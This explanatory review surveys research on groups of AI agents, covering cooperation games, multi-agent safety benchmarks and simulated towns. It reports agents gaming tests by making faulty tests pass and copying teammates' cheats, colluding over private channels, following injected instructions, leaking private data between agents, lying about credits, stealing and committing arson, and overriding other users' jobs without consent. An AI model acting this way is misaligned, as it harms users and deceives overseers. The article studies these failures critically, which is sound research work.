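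In another successor, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents write rules for the lake as short programs and vote on them. The rules can fine an agent, move fish between agents or expel a member. In the hardest version, the lake can't feed all five agents. They readily drafted laws that would save the group by removing one of them, but almost never passed them.

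### Hundreds of agents

Querying a language model for every move becomes expensive in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided this by having each model describe a strategy in words and then write it as a program. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for selfish and for collective-minded strategies, and collected 9,216 programs for three games. Anyone can read and test the programs before using them.

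The programs played in groups of 4 to 256. In a game about a shared resource, groups of 64 that used only Gemini's collective strategies achieved about half of the possible welfare, although Gemini had done well in groups of four.

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and attitude of users who earn more. The table shows the final total welfare on a scale from 0% (the worst possible result) to 100% (the best).

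| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over in all three games. Willis and colleagues suggest that some small groups consist entirely of cooperators by chance and do well enough for others to copy them. But in the public goods game, group size also changes the incentive to cooperate. A player who contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 in a group of four and only 0.03 in a group of 64, so the player's net loss rises from 0.5 points to 0.97.

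In *CoopEval*, copying successful players had the opposite effect once agents could retaliate, use a mediator or sign contracts. The agents in this study were anonymous and could not communicate, so they had few ways to enforce cooperation. The results are a reason for caution about deployments that lack such arrangements, but they don't show that large groups of agents must become selfish.

### Cooperating well or cooperating like people

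Total gain is the simplest measure of good cooperation, but it can conflict with fairness. In the invented strike, the five workers earn the most together (685) when one stays at work and benefits from the others' sacrifice. If all five strike, they earn equal amounts, but the total falls to 675. When the lake in GovSim's successor is too small for five agents, an agent that votes against expelling anyone lowers the group's chance of survival, but many people would still think it behaved decently.

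Resistance to exploitation is also a poor goal by itself, because an agent can achieve it by never cooperating. In the game that Huynh and colleagues used, whoever pays least earns more than the others in the same group, whether or not the group succeeds. When they simulated copying within a single group of six, Qwen therefore spread the most. At a risk of 0.9, groups selected this way reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for groups of models chosen at random.

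Likeness to people is another standard. In the original human experiment with these rules, groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 0.9 and in none when it was 0.1. Gemini's groups always reached it, which makes Gemini a poor model of people at both risk levels. It is still a better agent than a person to have in the group when the risk is high, but it is wasteful when the risk is low, because each player pays 20 to avoid an expected loss of 4. In M3-BENCH, all eleven models likewise scored higher than people for their behaviour in a shared-resource game (82 to 94, against 79), although Xie and colleagues caution that higher scores are not always better.

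In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than when partners kept changing. The human pattern is sensible here because only a fixed partner can retaliate. Most of the small open models cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or cooperated more when partners changed. An agent that ignores the difference between the conditions is unlike people and easy to exploit.

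## How do safety benchmarks test groups of agents?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, for example by fixing prices in a market. Tests such as ALEM and CoopEval cover the first two. Safety benchmarks mostly deal with collusion and with the harm that one bad agent can do through the others.

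Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make such failures more likely, including private information, the shape of the network and feedback between agents that adapt to one another. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) objects that researchers can use such a list to name collusion but not to determine which interaction rules, information or mix of agents produces it.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulates fifteen risks, varying only features of the interaction, such as who can talk to whom, and leaving the agents' roles and prompts unchanged. In one simulation, agents compete for cheap computing time and can pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue. Two agents sometimes fast-tracked each other and kept the rest waiting, and the researchers varied the fee to see how it affected this behaviour. In another, teams followed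 clear instructions and organised themselves when given very vague ones, but did worst when the instructions were moderately vague. Huang and colleagues call such failures a "social intelligence risk" because groups reproduce familiar human failings without being told to.

### Many topics, one kind of test

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026, nine of which test groups of agents. It records each benchmark's topic and six features of its method: where the danger comes from, how realistic the environment is, what the agents can do, how the scoring works, whether it looks at single acts or wider patterns, and whether it also measures usefulness.

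The nine benchmarks cover collusion, fraud, privacy, manipulation by a compromised member and the spread of harmful behaviour through a team. But all nine run in closed test environments with a fixed set of tools, and six measure only safety, so their scores don't distinguish a careful team from one that refuses everything. Li and colleagues call this area "broad in topics but narrow in methodology". None of them measures cascading failures or slow, long-term effects in systems that people use, though Emergence World and work on how cheating spreads have since examined long runs and large populations.

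Relying on a narrow range of methods is a problem because how safe a model appears can depend on the method. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks for single agents. GPT-5.4 was among the safest when users openly asked for something harmful (4 percent unsafe), but in AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, it followed them every time. Grok 4.20 was the least safe on the first test (74 percent unsafe) and the safest on the second (40 percent). Agreement between the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance. One benchmark gave ten of the eleven models in this comparison a score of zero, so its ranking could hardly have agreed with the others. Some disagreement is also reasonable when tests measure different risks. None of the four benchmarks involves a group, so it is unknown whether the nine group benchmarks would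 agree with one another.

### What the final answer hides

Safety tests of a single agent usually check what the agent finally does or tells the user. Li and colleagues cite a finding that such checks miss 41.7 percent of privacy violations in groups. The finding comes from *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), which contains 1,000 office tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In a typical task, the agents had access to 29 sensitive items and needed three. To book a follow-up appointment, for instance, an agent needs the patient's name and preferences but not the diagnosis. Five models each did every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator delegated to a worker. The researchers counted a run as a leak if an unneeded item appeared anywhere they checked.

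| Where the item appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | none sent | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | none used | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

In 2,076 of the 4,979 runs, or 41.7 percent, the pair leaked in its messages or memory but not in its final output. Someone who checked only the output would have concluded that a second agent improves privacy. The 41.7 percent is a share of all runs, although both *AgentLeak* and Li and colleagues describe it as a share of violations. Since 68.9 percent of runs leaked somewhere, checking only the output misses about 60 percent of the runs that leak, rather than 41.7 percent.

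Messages leaked in 69 percent of runs without any attack and in 66 percent under the strongest attacks, so attacks had little effect and the leaks came from ordinary delegation. The rate depended heavily on the model, with messages leaking in 28 percent of runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96 percent for Mistral Large. All five models tested are now old, so these rates are dated.

It is debatable whether a message between agents in the same system counts as a violation. El Yagoubi and colleagues count it as one because privacy laws require organisations to share only what a task needs, but they distinguish such a leak from harm, which requires somebody to misuse the data. The last row of the table also compares leaks in three places with leaks in one, although a single agent can also leak outside its final output, for example in its logs. In a smaller test, when the researchers filtered internal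 messages and memory, internal leaks fell from 31.5 to 2.4 percent of runs and task success fell from 78.6 to 73.9 percent. *Loose Lips* (2026) adds that *AgentLeak* doesn't isolate inappropriate disclosures in conversations between agents with lasting memories.

SafeAgents, another of the nine, directly compares teams with single agents. According to Li and colleagues' summary, attacks on a set of coding tasks succeeded 62.5 percent of the time against one agent and 83.7 percent of the time against a team with a central coordinator.

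### TAMAS: safe and still useful

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests a team of four specialised agents in each of five fields: education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each team faces ten cases of each of six attacks, for a total of 300 cases, and the benchmark also includes 100 harmless tasks. In three of the attacks, the attacker puts a malicious instruction in the user's request, hides it in material the agents read, or falsely attributes the request to someone in authority. In the other three, the attacker controls members of the team, so that one agent sabotages the work, several work together towards a harmful goal, or two with similar jobs contradict each other.

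The benchmark gives every team a safety score for its response to the attacks and a usefulness score for the harmless tasks. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

2 × safety × usefulness / (safety + usefulness).

A team that refused everything would score 100 for safety, 0 for usefulness and 0 overall.

| Model and team design | Safety | Usefulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AutoGen, central coordinator | 36.5 | 79.0 | 50.0 |
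| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, AutoGen, fixed order | 54.5 | 17.0 | 25.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoGen, central coordinator | 32.3 | 26.1 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CrewAI, fixed order | 91.5 | 72.2 | 80.7 |

AutoGen and CrewAI are software frameworks for building teams of agents. Kavathekar and colleagues conclude that CrewAI teams are safer, possibly because CrewAI assigns tasks before the work starts. But this conclusion depends heavily on one model, Llama. Without Llama, teams with a central coordinator have an average safety score of 30.5 in CrewAI and 30.9 in AutoGen for the same six models. Kavathekar and colleagues attribute Llama's results in CrewAI to more frequent refusals, but refusals can't explain why Llama also became much better at harmless tasks.

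The most effective attacks, malicious requests and false claims of authority, also work against a single agent. They succeeded about 80 percent of the time in some team designs. Collusion succeeded in only 3 to 13 percent of cases on average across the three AutoGen designs. The agents almost never refused to collude, but in most cases they tried and failed. The benchmark scored an attack as unsuccessful even when one of two colluding agents had done its part. Because the attacker's prompts tell the agents to collude, the benchmark doesn't test whether they would do so by themselves.

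### Collusion as a loss to the group

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that share a goal, such as scheduling meetings, dividing up software jobs or transferring patients between hospitals. The agents talk for several rounds and then act. A formula gives the value of every possible combination of actions, so the researchers can calculate regret, the value of the best joint outcome minus the value of the outcome reached.

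Suppose that three agents each take one of three software jobs, and the group earns the sum of their points.

| Agent | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 2 |

The best division gives job 1 to A, job 3 to B and job 2 to C, for 9 + 6 + 7 = 22 points. If A and B secretly agree to maximise their combined points, B takes job 2 instead. Together they earn 17 instead of 15, C is left with job 3, and the group earns 9 + 8 + 2 = 19. The regret is 22 − 19 = 3.

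An honest group that planned badly could have the same regret. Some coalitions benefit themselves without harming the group as a whole, which leaves regret at zero. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compare each result with runs in which the agents had no private channel, and add a second measure, coalition advantage. For each agent, they calculate how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. Coalition advantage is the average of this figure for outsiders minus the average for coalition members.

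The second measure can also fail to detect C's loss. If a job that another agent has taken earns nothing, C could not have improved its result by switching jobs on its own. Its individual regret is then 0, like that of A and B, so the coalition advantage is 0 even though C has lost 5 points.

In the main experiment, two agents received a private channel. Their prompts stayed entirely cooperative in one condition and instructed them to maximise their joint points in the other. GPT-5.4 scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

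| Change compared with no private channel | Cooperative prompts | Prompts to favour each other |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Judge's score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when given a secret channel, even unprompted. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which is weak support for this. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would show a rise about a third of the time, and 15 or more about 1 percent of the time. The channel also gives the pair more room to coordinate, and Nakamura and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. In their example of an unprompted private message, an agent suggests that the two avoid duplicating work. Giving another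 pair an equally large channel that everyone can read would help separate the two effects.

### Messages, outcomes or both?

Researchers disagree about what should count as evidence of collusion. One argument for using outcomes is that agents can collude without discussing it. In one of the simulations by Huang and colleagues, sellers' agents drifted towards high prices although they had no channel for making a plan, so a judge reading their messages would have found no evidence of collusion. Warnings against collusion often failed to stop such behaviour while it remained profitable. Another argument is that the outcomes are what harm customers and colleagues. In their summary of *COLOSSEUM*, Li and colleagues say that a model judge is not enough and that detecting collusion reliably requires measuring regret.

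Agents' messages can reveal a plan to collude even when the plan fails. Nakamura and colleagues describe "collusion on paper", in which agents agree to collude but then often choose harmless actions, sometimes because they lack the means to carry out the plan. In the hospital simulation, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually got what they wanted, while coalitions of ordinary departments often didn't. An operator who looked only at outcomes wouldn't learn what the departments intended until after giving them more power. Messages can also help distinguish a conspiracy from a planning mistake.

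Nakamura and colleagues recommend using both measures. Coalition advantage and the judge's score were almost unrelated across their nineteen models (correlations of −0.24 and −0.14), so neither can replace the other. Using both is sensible for an audit, but it can't settle the hardest case, when a pair does well and its messages look innocent. The agents may have hidden their collusion, or they may just have worked well together. The method also requires the auditor to know which agents belong to the coalition, which is rarely possible outside an experiment. Two countermeasures work without deciding whether agents colluded. Reading private channels and checking agents' claims against shared records each significantly reduced collusion in tests.

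### How many harmful agents does it take?

TAMAS and *COLOSSEUM* use small teams. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulates financial communities of 100 to 2,000 agents that exchange messages and trade in a shared market for 30 days. Some agents are harmful and, in the main scenario, promote an asset so they can sell it at an inflated price. A run counts as a collapse if, on any day, harmful messages have spread widely and either prices are badly distorted or trading has become very difficult.

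Collapse was rare when few agents were harmful, but became common as their share rose through a narrow range. In a community of 100 agents, the probability of collapse reached 50 percent when about five agents (4.7 percent) were harmful. In a community of 2,000, it reached 50 percent at 44 agents (2.2 percent). According to the curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted, doubling the community raises the number of harmful agents needed to reach that probability by about 71 percent and lowers their share by about 14 percent. A safety rule that allowed a fixed percentage of harmful agents would therefore become less safe as the population grew, while one that allowed a fixed number would become stricter than necessary.

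The spread of messages mattered more than how readily agents followed one another. Doubling the average number of connections lowered the critical share of harmful agents by 1.7 percentage points, while making agents more conformist had no clear effect. When agents couldn't pass harmful messages on, the probability of collapse stayed below 50 percent across the range tested. The result doesn't hold for every kind of manipulation, since in a scenario with artificial trading volume the market never collapsed, even when 12 percent of agents were harmful.

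The main weakness is that very few of these agents use a language model. In the community of 2,000, at most ten do, and the others follow rules that the researchers wrote. With no language models, the critical share still fell, from 4.75 percent with 100 agents to 3 percent with 1,000. Zhang and colleagues also tried five other language models and got similar results, which is unsurprising when so few agents use one. The study is therefore closer to Schelling's grid than to Smallville. A community of only language-model agents might be harder to bring down, because they could recognise a manipulation that simple rules miss, or easier, because they could all fall for it at once.

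## What do long runs and large populations show about safety?

Nearly all the agents in *WolfSociety* followed fixed rules. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran the towns in *Emergence World* for 15 days with a language model controlling every resident.

Each town has ten agents with set roles, such as engineer, explorer or conflict mediator, and more than 40 places to visit. The agents receive live news and New York weather. They have more than 120 tools, which let them do things like send messages, write blogs, hug, steal and set buildings on fire. Some tools work only in certain places. For example, agents must go to the town hall to vote. Proposals can amend the constitution, add a tool or delete an agent, and they take effect in the program if they win 70 percent of the votes.

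Agents constantly lose energy and die when they run out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant.

The five towns differ only in which models run their agents. Four each use a single model, and the fifth has three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. The crime totals below come from *Emergence World*, a post by Emergence AI, which built the platform, and the rates come from Akkil and colleagues.

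| Town | Alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Crimes per 100 actions, own town | Crimes per 100 actions, same model in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | – | – |

The Claude agents spent much of their time legislating, adding 32 articles to the constitution and casting 98 percent of their votes in favour. In the Grok town, agents were punching and robbing one another within hours, and all ten were dead after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents died within a week because they did too little to stay alive. Their inactivity also explains their low crime total, since they committed about as many crimes per action as the Grok agents in the mixed town.

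### What counted as a crime

Akkil and colleagues define a crime as a successful punch, theft or act of arson, although Gizmodo wrote that the experiment didn't seem to define the term. Lying doesn't count, even though the rules forbid it. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases there, an agent begged others for credits and said it had none when the town's ledger showed that it had some. The researchers confirmed seven such cases in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. These counts exaggerate the difference, because a plea sent to five agents counts five times and the Grok agents had only four days in which to lie.

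The totals also differ by source. The company's post gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while Akkil and colleagues give 237. Their count includes one threat, although they exclude threats from their definition.

The prompts forbade violence but also gave agents reasons to use it. Every agent had to maintain its "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others as ways to do so, just before calling physical violence criminal. The conflict mediator's role description recommended physical confrontations. The arson tool's description told agents to use it only if their character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which a model playing a role could interpret as an instruction to act that way.

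All five towns had these prompts and tools, so the wording alone can't explain why the towns differed. It may explain why there was so much crime, and some models may follow such cues more readily than others. Testing this would have required a town with the same tools but no reward for punching.

### One incident against none

Emergence AI concludes that safety is "an ecosystem property" because Claude agents obeyed the law when they lived only with each other, but used intimidation and theft in a town they shared with other models. The evidence is three of 8,168 actions, all by a Claude agent called Kade against a Gemini agent called Flora. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice.

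This is one incident, compared with none in the Claude town. The company suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. But Claude may already have tended to retaliate, with nobody in its own town to provoke it.

The change in Grok was much larger. Akkil and colleagues think that law-abiding neighbours may have restrained the Grok agents. However, the three Grok agents in the mixed town held only three of the ten roles, not including conflict mediator, whereas the rate for the Grok town covers all ten. Crimes in the Grok town also tended to come in chains of retaliation, so the mixed population could have reduced crime by giving Grok agents less to retaliate against, even if norms had no effect.

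For the other three models, the rate changed little in absolute terms. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 91 percent of the crimes in the mixed town. In these data, an agent's model predicts its behaviour better than its neighbours do, except in Grok's case. Akkil and colleagues write that an agent's alignment is *partly* a function of the population, which fits the results better than the company's wording. They also suggest that crime in the mixed town may have levelled off because the agents restrained themselves, but according to the company's post, it levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

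All the figures come from one "representative" run per town. The team ran each configuration several times and reports that the general pattern was the same, but doesn't give the numbers from the other runs. Since agents in one town influence one another, each town is closer to a single observation than to ten independent ones. These figures therefore don't show how much Grok's count of 183 crimes would vary by chance.

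The models were also unevenly matched. The Fast, Flash and mini models are cheap versions, and Grok ran without reasoning, whereas Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, above Haiku. Akkil and colleagues decline to rank the models for reasons like these. *Fortune* still called Claude the safest in its headline for Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026).

### How cheating spreads

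Controlled experiments give better evidence that other agents can change a model's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that input.

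Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code and see whether the program had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

These figures probably overstate the influence of teammates, because they appear to come from teams whose records contained their own members' work. If agents are more tempted to cheat on some problems than others, teams with those problems would see more cheats and also be more inclined to cheat. The team instructions also included a sentence saying that the program accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid showed this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

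A better comparison comes from an experiment in which Vaid planted the records and varied only the number of accepted cheats in them.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single cheat therefore raised the rate by 41 to 77 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 was unaffected and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. That may not hold for Claude models in general, because in *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems* (2026), which Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

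It is less clear that the influence is social. When the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. Much of the effect may come from seeing code that works. Approval also matters. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. But rejecting cheats gives only weak protection against further cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record helps.

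Warnings from honest teammates worked better when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82 percent copied one the program had accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 percent. The agents then received a new problem, and none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat. A trick for one problem seems to have spread through the networks, rather than a lasting willingness to cheat.

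The habit lasted longer within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent cheated on the next, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39 percent compared with 32 percent).

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

A team can also become less safe without any member breaking a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. On the team, a project manager divided the job among eight coders, who couldn't message one another.

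In one task, they had to write a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs 4,000 dollars and discharging one costs 500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than 1,000 dollars per patient on average. If it treats n patients, staying within the budget requires

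4,000n + 500 × (100 − n) ≤ 100,000,

so n can be at most 14. But 28 of the patients have sepsis, so even a perfect program would miss half of them if it kept to the budget. The share of cases it catches, which serves as the safety score, largely shows which goal its makers put first.

Over about 30 runs per condition, teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models, wrote programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than programs written by a single Mythos agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles that attract views without spreading misinformation, Mythos had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't use a model's capability or its result on another task to predict how much less safe a team will be than a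 single agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the sepsis gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to leave a problem to others who are present. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Many coders followed instructions and worked only on their assigned part, which was sensible for each of them but left nobody to check the whole program.

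In a regression across all five models, a single agent scored 0.241 higher than a team on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the three behaviours to the regression reduced the difference to 0.039, so they account for 84 percent of the gap. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random and the model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

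The remedies are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the teams themselves.

| Change to the sepsis team | Gain in safety score | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 0.125 | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 0.152 | 6% |
| One coder leads on safety and may edit any file | 0.264 | 76% |
| Specification and safety lead | 0.318 | 62% |

The gain from the group chat was not statistically significant. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Unlike the safety lead, the specification seems to work by making each coder more cautious, not by getting anyone to test the whole program. To check that the remedies did more than mention safety, Srinivasan and colleagues also tested a single agent with extra safety instructions. The combined remedy brought the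 sepsis teams into the range of the single agents. All the teams ran on Claude, so other companies' models may respond differently.

### One agent each or one for everybody

The agents in those teams all worked on one job. In Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen's *Worse Together* (2026), each agent has its own user, and the users share a scarce resource. The study compares these teams with a single agent that serves all the users, across 77 scenarios and up to five models, usually with 20 runs per scenario. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

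| What the users share | Measure | One shared agent | One agent each, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's computing budget | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Time to merge code before a deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar, facts scattered over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

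In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip for which one user had made a particular request. The shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The shared agent sees every user's request, so it has an advantage in information as well as in coordination. The clinic results help separate these advantages. When facts were scattered, Opus 5 teams failed to get some patients an appointment in time, and in 80 percent of those cases some agent had all the facts about the patient by the end of the run. In the laboratory, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from four to sixteen agents.

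Some failures came from the messaging software. The personal assistant that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of runs it ordered before the message appeared in its prompt. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they reran them without the block.

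Separate agents sometimes do better than a shared agent. In laboratories with four or eight users, Claude teams outperformed the shared agent once a team lead ranked jobs by value. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' score from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. The shared agent scored 84.3 percent, but without those instructions.

The group's result can also hide how agents treat other users. In the laboratory, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run on average. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it.

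### Open-ended worlds and controlled experiments

The controlled studies leave little doubt that a model can behave worse among other agents than it does alone. Safety still depends on the model as well as the population, because the same accepted cheat led nearly every Luna agent to cheat but no Opus 5.5 agent. The studies also suggest remedies that are more practical than surrounding a model with better-behaved agents. An operator can change what a shared record labels as accepted, who has authority over the whole job and when an agent must read its messages.

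Each of these studies tests a failure that its designers anticipated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and Srinivasan and colleagues set goals that no program could meet all at once. These experiments show what happens under a particular pressure, but not how often agents will face it.

Open-ended worlds can reveal failures that nobody planned to measure. Agents in four of Emergence World's five towns lied about money, although the simulation had no tool for doing so. The last survivors of the mixed town spent days preparing to welcome a new agent that the program never created. An agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own deletion. The length of a run also matters. Another agent, Kade, retaliated only on day 10, so an hour-long test would have made it look peaceful.

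Emergence World lacks a comparison for any of these incidents. It varied the model but never the prompts, the tools or the provocation. The company's post still ends by calling for formally verified safety architectures, which place mathematically proven limits on what agents can do, although none of the five towns tested one.

The two methods could work together. Akkil and colleagues have released their logs and prompts, so a researcher could rebuild Kade's situation on day 10 and run it thirty times with Kade's home burned down and thirty times with the home intact. Replacing Flora with a stranger who had done no harm would show whether Kade was retaliating or had become generally willing to steal. These short runs would take far less computation than sixty new towns. Other questions need many complete runs. For example, Akkil and colleagues think that a town's first week may predict how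 it ends, but they can't test this on the same five towns they drew the idea from.
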